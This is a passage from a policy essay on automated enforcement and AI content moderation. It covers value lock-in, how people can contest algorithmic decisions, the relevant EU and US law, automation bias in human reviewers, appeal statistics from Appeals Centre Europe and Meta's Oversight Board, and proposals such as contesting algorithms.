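If conditions moved steadily away from *C*, the same equations imply that people's values would follow at only half the speed, so the gap between what they valued and what suited them would grow without limit unless the developer revised *C*. This is more serious than the delay in the basic model. Tomašev and colleagues regard the long-term social effects of fixed developer values as an important unanswered question.

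The researchers propose adaptive alignment for assistants that learn from their users. The assistant's influence would fall as the person's distance from *E* grew, and return to normal once the person had caught up. In their simulations, this worked best when the assistant also learned faster during the change. When its influence fell but it didn't learn faster, its outdated picture of the person remained and later pulled the person back.

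Nobody can observe *E*. The researchers accept that a real assistant would have to rely on indirect signals, and that adjusting very quickly could make it swing back and forth. People also disagree about *E* more than about almost anything else. An assistant that loosened its hold only when it thought society had found better values would have to take a side in the dispute it was supposed to leave open. Making the assistant learn faster avoids some of these problems because it only requires knowing about the user. In the table, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24.

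### From influence to enforcement

In both the lock-in model and the DeepMind model, an AI changes what people believe or value because they listen to it. Neither model includes sanctions such as fines, which can make drivers obey a rule they still think is absurd. Compliance can therefore hide disagreement.

These models apply to enforcement only if somebody mistakes compliance for agreement. The driver might, if years of obeying the rule persuade him that it is right. Whoever maintains the rule might also make this mistake. If a platform deletes posts that break a rule and then trains its next moderation model on the posts that remain, or asks the remaining users whether they like the rule, it counts the effects of its own enforcement as independent support. This is the same double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe, except that the apparent agreement comes from punishment instead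 of persuasion. In the Facebook study, people whose comments the software had deleted went on to break the rules less often, so their later comments would contain fewer signs that anyone had ever objected.

Errors are more plausibly self-reinforcing in some systems than in others. The seatbelt law in Western Australia does not update itself from photographs of drivers, although a minister could still cite high compliance as proof that the public approves. Fines can also make errors less likely to reinforce themselves by creating resentment, as many people there began to object to the law or the cameras only after they received a notice. An AI assistant that refuses a request and explains why is more worrying, because it can enforce a norm and argue for it in the same reply, to someone who may trust its judgement. If its developer then learns from those users' reactions, the assistant can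 influence the opinions that shape which norms it enforces later.

Even then, the figures for the threshold and the lags do not apply to sanctions, because they describe trust and influence, and nobody has measured the equivalent quantities for a sanction. An assessor can still ask the operator where the evidence for updating the rule comes from, and whether that evidence would look any different if the rule were wrong.

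### Losing the habit of asking

An error can also last because people stop looking for it. In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Delacroix (2018) calls human beings "lazy normative animals" who care how the world ought to be but gladly let habit and authority spare them the effort of working it out. She does not object to this in moderation, but she fears that computer systems will take over so much of the effort that people's "moral muscles" waste away. People would then be unable to question their practices even if something went badly wrong.

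The argument depends on Delacroix's view that ethics is always unfinished, because human beings change as they learn to live together. On this view, asking how to live matters at least as much as any particular answer, since it renews the stock of ideas that other people draw on when they make their own judgements. If the question had a final answer, a machine could in principle find it, and people would lose little by no longer asking.

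She is also wary of systems that infer people's values from their behaviour. Such systems tend to reinforce the status quo because they treat a rare act of moral courage as an isolated exception. A system that learned the norms of buses in Montgomery, Alabama, from the passengers of 1955 would have treated the few refusals to obey segregated seating as noise, because far more passengers obeyed.

Günther's later worry about drivers who never have to apply a rule is similar, and Delacroix likewise offers no data. The comparison with muscles may not hold, since someone who lets a machine handle parking rules could have more energy for other moral questions. Human institutions dull people's judgement too. Delacroix quotes G. K. Chesterton's remark that the horrible thing about judges and policemen is that they have "got used to it" and see only the usual man in the usual place. Chesterton was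 describing courts without computers, so automation is at most one cause of the problem.

Her argument fits the people who run an enforcement system better than the people it punishes. A parent with an A$550 fine has good reason to ask whether the law is fair. The adjudicators who have replaced the roadside officer see only a photograph, and legislators may hear even less about individual cases. If any group becomes less likely to question a rule, it will probably be the officials best placed to change it.

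Delacroix wants designers to build systems that both support professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, and regularly disturb them. The systems would keep asking users for their own judgement, and would sometimes show them a provocative scenario or a short film of a case from someone else's point of view. A camera programme could do this by occasionally giving its adjudicators the driver's account along with the photograph, and asking whether the rule ought to apply as well as whether the driver broke it. Their answers would not be a by-product of compliance, so they could count as separate evidence about the rule.

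## Whether a person can contest a decision

A driver who gets a fine from a camera knows things that the adjudicator does not, such as how a child's belt came to slip. An appeal should bring that knowledge to someone who can act on it. For this to work, the driver needs

- notice of the decision while there is still time to respond
- a reason, including the rule that the decision applied
- access to the evidence behind it
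- a reviewer with the power to change the result
- a standard that makes clear what the driver has to show
- a remedy that arrives soon enough to be useful.

A person with a good case can still lose if one item on the list is missing. Teddy Broe had a good case against Michigan's unemployment agency but missed its notices. Lisa, the Perth mother, had most of the items on the list, but the standard was unfavourable to her because a reviewer would consider only whether the offence took place.

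### Reasons without evidence

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways a challenge to a decision can fail. A person may get no reason for the decision, or a reason but no evidence to check it against. Someone who has evidence may have nowhere to take it, or may face reviewers who follow no clear standard. Or the person may win without anything changing, as when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record. Stewart thinks researchers and legislators have worked mainly on the first problem, the lack of a reason. A person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 has a reason, but still cannot tell whether the software calculated the score correctly or how it scored similar people.

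Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the 120 that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. The one success without evidence was against California's unemployment agency, which had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits and gave way to public outcry and pressure from legislators. How well an organisation had explained its decision made no visible difference. Challengers with evidence succeeded between 92 and 94 per cent of the time whether the explanation was detailed, partial or absent, and the four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

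Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly accounts for this pattern. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and a judge may order disclosure because a case already looks strong. The coding makes the problem worse. Stewart coded every case alone and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so people with well-developed cases were likely to count as having evidence. Settlements of $50,000 or more also counted as successes. The study is more useful for showing where cases fail than for estimating how many more people would win with access to evidence.

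Two of the cases show how access to evidence can affect a challenge. In 2023 the American employment regulator won $365,000 from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software had been rejecting older applicants. The regulator could prove this by comparing many applications. In the other case, a Wisconsin court had sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a risk score. He could not compare his treatment with anyone else's or see how the software had weighted the facts about him, and in 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the use of the score. Sometimes a challenge fails on legal grounds before a court considers the evidence. Courts dismissed six of the suits, all against online platforms, at an early stage. Several were dismissed because of Section 230, an American statute that shields platforms from many claims about what their users post. Stewart counts these six as cases with full access to evidence,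 but the challengers had not yet been able to demand the platforms' records.

### Why an explanation often does not reveal a mistake

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that an explanation of a model is usually weak evidence about the decision being contested. In one of their examples, a school uses software to detect cheating. The school cannot observe whether a student cheated, so the software estimates the probability from features of her work, and the school penalises her if the estimate exceeds a threshold, τ.

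Let *p*(*x*) be the true proportion of cheats among students whose work has features *x*. The software does not know *p*, so it relies on an estimate learned from past cases, and someone may also have recorded the features wrongly. The student could try to establish any of four things, which get weaker down the list:

- The decision is normatively contestable if she did not cheat.
- It is epistemically contestable if *p*(*x*), for her correct features, falls on the other side of τ from the software's estimate.
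- It is somewhere contestable if the software would make that second kind of mistake about some student with similar features.
- The software is somewhere inaccurate if its estimate is off for some similar student, whether or not this changes a decision.

The first two can differ. Suppose that 95 per cent of students with her features cheated and the school's threshold for an accusation is 90 per cent. The school followed its policy when it accused her, even if she is among the 5 per cent who did not cheat. The last two do little to help her contest the accusation, since almost every model makes a mistake somewhere.

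Common explanations get no further than those last two, even when people combine them with sound intuitions. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the facts that would have changed the result. Suppose the school tells the student that the software would have cleared her if her essay had been 20 words shorter. She can reasonably reply that 20 words do not separate honest work from cheating, so the software must be wrong about one of the two versions. But its mistake might be clearing the shorter version, when it should have flagged both.

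Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the software's behaviour around one case and shows which features pushed the score up or down. A borrower might learn from it that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This suggests that the estimates are off somewhere near her case, but a corrected model might still refuse her. Her intuition that the result is an error could also be mistaken. For example, a very high income usually makes someone a safer borrower, but it sometimes comes from unstable self-employment.

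Counterfactual explanations are more useful for getting a better decision next time than for contesting a past one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the first of these recourse and distinguish it from contesting. A rejected job applicant who hears that one more internship would have got her an interview can look for an internship, but this doesn't help her find out whether the rejection was a mistake. Huang and Grote also note that developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, while a person who contests a decision has to find the error in it. Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

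### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision maker that takes its own standards seriously. The simplest is a correction to the data. If a bank has confused an applicant with someone of the same name, and its model would approve her with the right record, then the bank must either change its decision or stop trusting its model. To make this argument, she has to see her data and learn what the model's output would be with the right record. Michigan's claimants could have used this argument if they had weekly pay records, because the agency's software had used quarterly averages in place of weekly pay.

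A person can also supply information that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating might have handwritten notes, early drafts or a version history of her essay. Software with a fixed list of features cannot take these into account, so a human reviewer, such as her professor, has to examine them.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so two models that perform equally well overall can disagree about one person. Suppose that 70 out of 100 such models would reject an applicant and 30 would accept her. If she ought to be accepted, a model picked at random has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong about her. If she ought to be rejected, the chance is still 30 per cent.

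The split shows how much the result depended on luck. It doesn't mean that her rejection has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because the share of models that disagree doesn't determine whether the rejection is correct. A bank would find it awkward to defend a rejection that half of its equally good models contradict.

A person can use all three kinds of evidence to hold a decision maker to its own standards, which helps because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court. The evidence doesn't help someone who objects to the standard itself. It also works best when both sides want an accurate result, as an honest borrower and a bank usually do. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open what should happen when interests conflict, and a platform that wants to remove a troublesome user might not welcome proof that he broke no rules.

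Stewart proposes letting people run up to 50 tests of their own on each decision. In one hypothetical case, hiring software gives a 58-year-old called Maria a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Maria's test is also a counterfactual, but she chose which feature to change, and her choice points to age discrimination. She has a stronger argument than the student with the long essay, because an employer has no good reason to prefer the later date.

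Testing is riskier when people have something to gain from fooling the software. If a platform deleted someone's threat, that person could use the tests to find a wording that gets through. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to map a whole system, but they might be enough to reword one post. For content moderation, the proposal offers only limited access or access through a representative. Organisations could cheat too, by programming their software to detect a test and behave well during it, so regulators would need to run unannounced checks.

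### What the law provides

The main European, British and Californian rules cover different parts of the list.

| Law | What it gives the person | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a right to contest the decision | Covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects; a law that authorises automated decisions can set its own safeguards |
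| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 17 | A statement of reasons for a restriction, including whether the platform used automation | No general right to inspect the system |
| DSA, Article 20 | A free complaint to the platform, which software alone may not decide | The platform reviews its own decision |
| DSA, Article 21 | Review by a certified independent body | The result does not bind the platform |
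| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision | No right to have the decision changed |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest | Permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances than the GDPR |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Notice, information about the decision, and a right to opt out or, in some cases, to appeal to a person | Cover businesses, not government; compliance begins in January 2027 |

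Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation could try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The ruling did not give people any way to test the score.

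In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce their result. It suggested that it might be enough to tell them how much the result would have changed with different data. A company could therefore satisfy the court with a counterfactual explanation and still leave a person unable to show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can support stronger rights, including a chance to test the model with corrected data, because it requires organisations to correct inaccuracies. Courts may not share this reading of the regulation.

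Article 86 of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so Article 86 may not yet cover a particular system. In the United States, Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's rules take effect in January 2027, too late for someone facing a decision in 2026.

### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Many of these rights lead to review by a person, who may simply agree with the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82 per cent to about 46 per cent.

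Reviewers do not always defer to software. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Pennsylvania who decide which calls to a child-welfare hotline need investigation. Because of a fault, the staff's software showed the wrong risk score for some calls. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

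Access to the evidence doesn't fully explain the difference, because the radiologists had the scans in front of them. Experience may also matter, since it helped the radiologists, and the hotline staff had judged calls before the software arrived. This is worrying for a system that has been running for many years, because reviewers who have always seen the software's answer may never develop the independent judgement to challenge it.

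Reviewers of automated enforcement also have a mixed record. Queensland's second round of checks stopped many fines, but staff in Michigan had to follow the same decision trees as the fraud software and so made the same mistakes.

An operator can test its reviewers by mixing in cases that it knows the software got wrong. If the reviewers approve most of these errors, the review adds little beyond delay and the appearance of care. Some organisations will say that the reviewer reached the same conclusion as the software independently. Stewart responds that the organisation should explain the score if it influenced the reviewer, and otherwise explain why it uses the software at all.

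### Appeals against social media platforms

Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions by platforms in two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million, according to European Commission figures that Agence Europe reported in February 2026. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, and hardly any to remove posts that someone had reported as illegal.

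Users can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, with some reference to human rights. It therefore looks mainly for mistakes in how the platform applied those policies. In the year to September 2026, it received 43,000 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 74 per cent of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

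Those cases were a minority of the Centre's decisions. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* breaks down the total of more than 16,800. The Centre reviewed the content in nearly 5,000 cases. In another 10,000, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content and the Centre found for the user by default. In the remaining 1,950, it found for the platform because the dispute fell outside Article 21. A default decision penalises the platform for not cooperating and is not evidence that the platform treated the user wrongly.

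The 74 per cent figure also combines two opposite complaints. Some users want their own posts or accounts back, while others want the platform to remove something it left up. A Turkish news report, *ACE, ilk şikayette kaldırılmayan içeriklerin yüzde 74'ünü itirazla kaldırttı*, gives counts for the second group. The Centre reviewed 1,098 posts that users had reported as scams and found that 940 broke the rules. It also reviewed 1,872 posts reported as hate speech and found that 82 per cent did. According to the headline, these appeals got the posts removed, but the Centre cannot ensure their removal.

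The scam and hate speech cases make up about three-fifths of the content the Centre reviewed. Without them, its rate of disagreement falls to roughly 60 per cent, and some of the remaining cases also concerned content left up. Its disagreement rate for YouTube, 93 per cent, provides almost no evidence about wrongful removals, because nearly all the YouTube content it reviewed must still have been online. The Centre asked Google for more than 850 items that were no longer public and received two.

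Appeals Centre Europe's earlier *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) separates the complaints more clearly, though its period overlaps with the later one by six months. Of the decisions it reviewed, the Centre overturned 63 per cent of those to leave content up, 52 per cent of nearly 600 removals and 35 per cent of fewer than 150 suspensions. People whom a platform had punished thus won less often than people who wanted it to act against someone else. The figures cover both human and automated decisions, so they do not measure the accuracy of software.

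People with suspended accounts have the most trouble getting a real review. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* reports that Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they could not find the post behind a suspension, or sent only the text of the user's profile. This is Stewart's problem of having no evidence, except that here the reviewer lacks it too. But the Centre decided nearly 100 suspension cases with the content in September 2026, up from about 10 in May. In June, Meta's Oversight Board said that one of Meta's bans raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

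Platforms do not have to follow the Centre's decisions, so a user who wins may still get nothing, and platforms do not consistently report whether they have complied. Some do comply. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, as the rules required, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. In the year to March 2026, the Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision. A photographer can perhaps wait that long, but a shop that sells through its account might not survive the delay, and a post about an election would be useless by then.

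The Centre's funding is another reason to be cautious about its rates. It started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. RTÉ (2025) reported that it would charge the platforms a fee for each case, while users paid nothing. The grant might make people suspect it of favouring Meta, and the fees give it a reason to attract more disputes by finding for users. None of this shows that its decisions are biased, but a second body could check by judging a sample of the same cases without knowing what the Centre decided.

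### Why overturn rates mislead

Even a perfectly independent reviewer sees only the cases that people bring. In a hypothetical example, a platform removes 1 million posts, and 5 per cent of the removals are wrong. Of the 50,000 people it wronged, 4 per cent (2,000) appeal. Of the 950,000 whose posts did break the rules, 0.5 per cent (4,750) appeal anyway. If the reviewers never make a mistake, 2,000 of the 6,750 appeals succeed, or about 30 per cent.

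The platform's true error rate is 5 per cent, so 50,000 of its million removals were wrong, and 48,000 of those still stand after 2,000 reversals. A critic could wrongly conclude that the platform errs 30 per cent of the time, and the platform could wrongly claim that 99.8 per cent of its removals were sound because it reversed only 2,000.

In general, if a share *e* of removals is wrong, a share *a* of the wrongly sanctioned appeal and a share *b* of the rightly sanctioned appeal, the overturn rate under perfect review is

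*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

The rate therefore depends on who appeals as much as on how often the platform is wrong. The first row below repeats the example, and the others change one or two of its assumptions.

| Wrong removals per million | Wrongly sanctioned who appeal | Rightly sanctioned who appeal | Appeals that succeed | Wrong removals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4% | 0.5% | 30% | 48,000 |
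| 50,000 | 4% | 2% | 10% | 48,000 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 0.5% | 81% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 29% | 8,000 |

The platform in the third row looks worst because it has the highest overturn rate, but it corrects ten times as many mistakes as the platform in the first row. The first and last platforms have almost identical appeal figures, although one leaves six times as many errors in place as the other. An operator could also lower its overturn rate without improving anything by telling its reviewers to side with the software.

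YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with files supplied by copyright owners and claims matches on the owners' behalf, almost always automatically. YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) counted more than 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 per cent of them and won 60 per cent of those disputes. These figures alone cannot establish whether nearly all the undisputed claims were correct or whether most of the wronged uploaders gave up. The 60 per cent is also an unreliable measure of how many disputed claims were mistaken, because the copyright owner who made the claim is the first to review the dispute and loses if it does not respond in time.

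Some people do not appeal because they never see the notice, and others because they expect to lose or do not care enough about one deleted comment to spend an evening on it. An operator can recheck a random sample of unchallenged decisions and ask people who did not appeal why they gave up. The share of wronged people who appeal is the most informative figure in the example, and it cannot be calculated from the number of appeals alone.

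### Appeals written with AI

AI may raise that share by making appeals easier to write. People who are short of time, or who write poorly in the language of the form, have the most to gain. The Guardian's *Chatbot lawyer overturns 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York* (2016) describes an early example, a free chatbot called DoNotPay that asked drivers a few questions and drafted their appeals. The drivers reportedly won 160,000 of 250,000 cases, or 64 per cent.

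The figure came from the chatbot's creator and has the usual problems of an overturn rate. The chatbot's questions may have discouraged people with weak cases, and nobody compared its users with similar drivers who wrote their own letters. The chatbot was also a scripted program, much simpler than current language models. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company behind it of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. Still, many of those drivers would probably not have appealed otherwise, and each successful appeal corrected an error.

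When appealing takes little effort, more people with no case also appeal. Suppose AI makes both groups in the first row of the table ten times as likely to appeal. Successful appeals rise from 2,000 to 20,000, and the overturn rate stays at 30 per cent. But reviewers now face 67,500 appeals. At ten minutes each, their work grows from about 1,100 hours to more than 11,000. If the platform hires no more reviewers, each appeal gets one minute, and reviewers that rushed are likely to accept the software's answer.

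The result is worse if rule-breakers take up the new tools faster, as a spammer with hundreds of blocked accounts might well do. If 40 per cent of those wrongly sanctioned and 20 per cent of those rightly sanctioned appealed, reviewers would face 210,000 appeals and find about nine in ten of them groundless. They could easily start rejecting appeals out of habit. The platform might also be tempted to let another program decide the appeals, although the DSA forbids platforms from deciding complaints by software alone.

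Appeals Centre Europe gives some reason to think that reviewers can keep up with rising appeals. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, for reasons that include its expansion to Instagram and to suspended accounts. It has since more than doubled its review team and cut its average turnaround by two weeks. Charging platforms for each case makes this easier, because the money for reviewers grows with the number of appeals. It also gives platforms a reason to make fewer mistakes. A public agency with a fixed budget would not get more money as appeals rose, so a surge would mean longer waits for everyone.

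AI is less help to someone who cannot obtain the evidence. It can write a fluent letter about a suspended account, but it cannot supply the post that led to the suspension if the platform withholds it. AI-written appeals may also make reviewing harder, because reviewers can no longer take a detailed, well-organised appeal as a sign of a serious case. They would have to rely more on documents and records, which the operator usually holds.

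## Whether anyone can contest the rule itself

Suppose a platform bans pictures of the leaders of violent organisations. In one year its software removes 50,000 posts under this rule, and 1,000 of them show actors or people who merely look like a leader. All 1,000 users appeal and win. Another 10,000 of the removed posts come from teachers, museums and journalists, and do show the leaders the software identified. If these users appeal, they lose, because their pictures break the rule and the reviewer only decides whether a picture breaks it.

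The appeals system has worked perfectly, but the rule hasn't changed. The platform can even cite the 1,000 reversals as evidence that it enforces the rule fairly. Now suppose one teacher's case reaches someone with the power to decide whether the rule should cover history lessons. If that person decides it shouldn't, the platform has to add an exception. The exception protects everyone who posts such a picture later. If the platform also applies it to past removals, it restores all 10,000 posts, including those of people who never appealed.

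A test case is meant to settle a rule for everyone, but it can backfire. Eric Loomis challenged the risk score used in his sentencing and lost, so later defendants in Wisconsin faced a ruling that upheld such scores. An operator can also keep a rule out of court by canceling the fine of whoever has the strongest case, since a judge then usually has nothing left to decide.

Ordinary appeals can do little to change a rule, as Michigan's fraud detector shows. Appeals resolved thousands of cases, but it was warnings from staff that led the agency to stop the software from deciding fraud on its own.

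### The channels for changing a rule

A legislature can change any law. Records like those from the New South Wales cameras can show where a rule causes trouble, but the legislature does not have to act on them. Dickinson, an American law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that legislatures and agencies move slowly and respond most to organised interests, which in technology means the largest companies. He also describes "ossification", in which agencies avoid making or amending rules because doing so involves so many procedural requirements, and issue informal guidance instead.

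Dickinson argues against new laws written for AI and would rather let courts adapt existing law by applying general principles to one dispute after another. But courts can do this only when people bring them disputes. Few people will hire a lawyer to contest a fine of A$550, and Custers expects automated enforcement to bring fewer disputes to court.

Automation helps the lawyers who remain. If an operator stores every decision with its reasons, a lawyer can search for the case that most clearly raises the question of whether the rule is valid, and show how many other people the rule affects. But the lawyer first has to get the records, which took a court order in the dispute over the humanities grants.

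An agency that wants to amend a regulation normally publishes a draft and invites comments. If it retrains its software instead, its decisions can change without public notice or consultation, while the published text stays the same. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) repeats this warning from earlier work by the legal scholars Calo and Citron. Abiri wants public institutions to adopt the rules for important AI systems openly and explain the trade-offs. Anyone could then petition for a change, and the institution would have to respond.

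People can also combine complaints that would not be worth pursuing alone. Software helps in one respect, because it gives them all the same complaint, as Michigan's wage averaging did. But each person sees only their own notice and may not know that others are affected. A collective claim can also end in compensation without changing the rule, or long after the rule has changed. Michigan's settlement came more than eight years after the agency changed its procedure.

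### What Meta's Oversight Board has changed

The remaining channel is a standing body that hears appeals and can comment on the rules. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example. Users can appeal to the Board after Meta has reviewed their case, and it selects a small number of cases to decide. Meta has to carry out the Board's decision about a particular post, but it can reject its recommendations about the rules.

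The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and gives a success rate of 74 per cent. That rate includes recommendations that Meta has implemented, is still working on, or says describe work it already does. The last group may involve no change. The changes the Board lists include that Meta now labels content made or altered with AI.

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). An appendix from Meta gives the current status of 89 of them.

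| Subject of the recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |

Meta had completed half of the recommendations about transparency but only 6 of the 43 about policy, which concern the rules themselves. The appendix presumably leaves out recommendations that Meta closed in earlier periods, so these proportions do not apply to all 326. Still, Meta seems to find it easier to publish more about its rules than to change them.

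One case, about protests in Iran, may have changed what many people could say. It concerned "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan against the country's then supreme leader that literally means "death to Khamenei". After the Board ruled on the case, which dated from 2022, Instagram posts containing the phrase rose by 29 per cent, according to Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog post about a report by the Board. The ruling may not account for the whole increase, since more protests could also have produced more posts. Turner's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025) also credits the Board with helping Meta to reduce over-enforcement, though this is the company's own assessment.

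Meta can also change its rules faster than the Board can respond. In January 2025 it dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on referring to women as property. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board criticised the overhaul in April and made 17 recommendations about it. Abiri cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's finding that the Board's dependence on Meta can limit its independence, its access to data and the effect of its decisions.

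### A rival algorithm

Courts often disagree about what a law means, and people can then criticise the rulings or press for a new law. In *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), the legal scholars Elkin-Koren and Perel argue that moderation software prevents such disputes because it applies one trade-off between free speech and harm everywhere, and nobody outside the company can see what that trade-off is.

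Elkin-Koren and Perel give the example of a post by Manny Marotta, a history graduate who reports events from a century ago as if they were news. In July 2021 he announced on Instagram, with a photograph, that Adolf Hitler had become leader of the Nazi party. Instagram removed the post automatically and rejected his appeal, confirming that the post related to "violence or dangerous organizations". They think Hitler's name or face probably triggered the removal. A court would have publicly weighed the post's educational value against its potential to mislead or incite.

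They propose that platforms run every post they intend to remove past a second system, which they call a contesting algorithm. Marotta's post would have gone through these steps:

1. Instagram's software flags the post for removal.
2. Instagram submits it to a public system whose standards come from independent bodies, such as the courts or civil society organisations.
3. If the public system also objects to the post, Instagram removes it.
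4. If the public system disagrees, the post stays up until either a human reviewer or a calculation based on both scores settles the matter.
5. Both systems learn from the result.

Whoever chooses the weights for the calculation in the fourth step could settle many of the disputes that the scheme is supposed to open up. Suppose that Instagram's software scores Marotta's post at 0.9, where 1 means a certain violation, and the public system scores it at 0.2. If posts above 0.5 come down, a simple average gives 0.55 and the post comes down without anyone having looked at it. If the public system's score counts double, the result is 0.43 and the post stays up.

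Much of the benefit would come from looking at many posts together. If the two systems disagreed about thousands of history posts in a month, people could see that Instagram was treating mentions of extremists as support for them, which they couldn't tell from any single notice. Elkin-Koren and Perel expect such patterns to give judges and the public something specific to debate. They would not force platforms to adopt any particular trade-off, partly because an American court might find that unconstitutional. A platform could therefore keep its rule even after the pattern was found.

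It is also unclear who could build the public system. Courts rule on too few posts to train a moderation model, so some organisation would have to turn their rulings into thousands of labelled examples, with money from the state or the platforms. Elkin-Koren and Perel suggest there might be several public systems based on different values. This would help, but somebody would still choose which organisations ran them, and a government could favour its allies.

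The scheme has practical problems too. A threat could stay online while the two systems' decisions conflicted, unless the law exempted urgent cases. If their decisions conflicted on a tenth of the 109,400 posts flagged on the hypothetical platform, reviewers would need about 1,800 hours at ten minutes a post. And because both systems learn from each result, their decisions might gradually converge until the contesting algorithm no longer raised objections, even though the public remained divided. To prevent this, the public system could learn only from the bodies that set its standards.

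Elkin-Koren and Perel also propose separating the functions of a platform's software. The same system now selects content and advertisements for users and enforces the rules on speech. They would have independent software enforce the law and leave the platform to apply its own commercial standards. This would not have helped Marotta, since Instagram removed his post under its own guidelines. It would also affect very little moderation in the EU, where platforms act almost entirely under their own terms.

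### Design choices and their costs

One simpler way for an operator to keep rules open to change is to automate only the core ones, whose breach does serious harm and which hardly anyone disputes. Meta moved in this direction in January 2025, when, The Star reports, it decided to aim its automated detection at content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and to stop scanning for "less severe policy violations". Mark Zuckerberg said that the earlier approach had led to too many mistakes, although the company published no error rates. The change leaves the people whom the other rules protect less protected, and the Board asked Meta to improve its enforcement against bullying and harassment. People can also agree on a core rule but disagree about what it covers. Hardly anyone wants terrorist groups recruiting on Instagram, but Marotta lost his post under a rule about dangerous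 organisations.

Enforcing a rule on only a sample reduces the number of people a bad rule punishes, and can also test whether the rule works. A road authority could run its seatbelt cameras in half of its districts, chosen at random, and compare injuries after a year. If injuries were no lower in the districts with cameras, that would be evidence against the rule or the way the authority enforces it, which records of fines alone cannot provide. But people in the other districts would lose any protection the cameras gave them, and drivers would be fined for something that goes unpunished a few streets away. Sampling also weakens deterrence. If cameras fined one offence in ten, a A$550 fine would average A$55 per offence, and the authority would have to raise the fine to A$5,500 to restore the original average.

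Keeping human discretion for novel cases lets someone notice when a rule does not fit, but it costs money and gives officials a chance to favour their friends. The operator also has to find the novel cases. If software passes on only the cases it classifies with low confidence, a person may never see a post like Marotta's, which the software could mistake for ordinary Nazi propaganda. It would be better to involve a person when the user requests it or a contesting algorithm flags the decision.

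A rule with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it, so its supporters have to act instead of its opponents. An expiry date would have forced legislatures to vote on their blasphemy laws long before they repealed them. Abiri recommends a milder arrangement, scheduled amendment cycles, in which the rule is reviewed at set times. With expiry dates, a deadlocked legislature could let an important protection lapse. A busy one might renew everything without reading it, so renewal should at least require a report on what enforcement has achieved.

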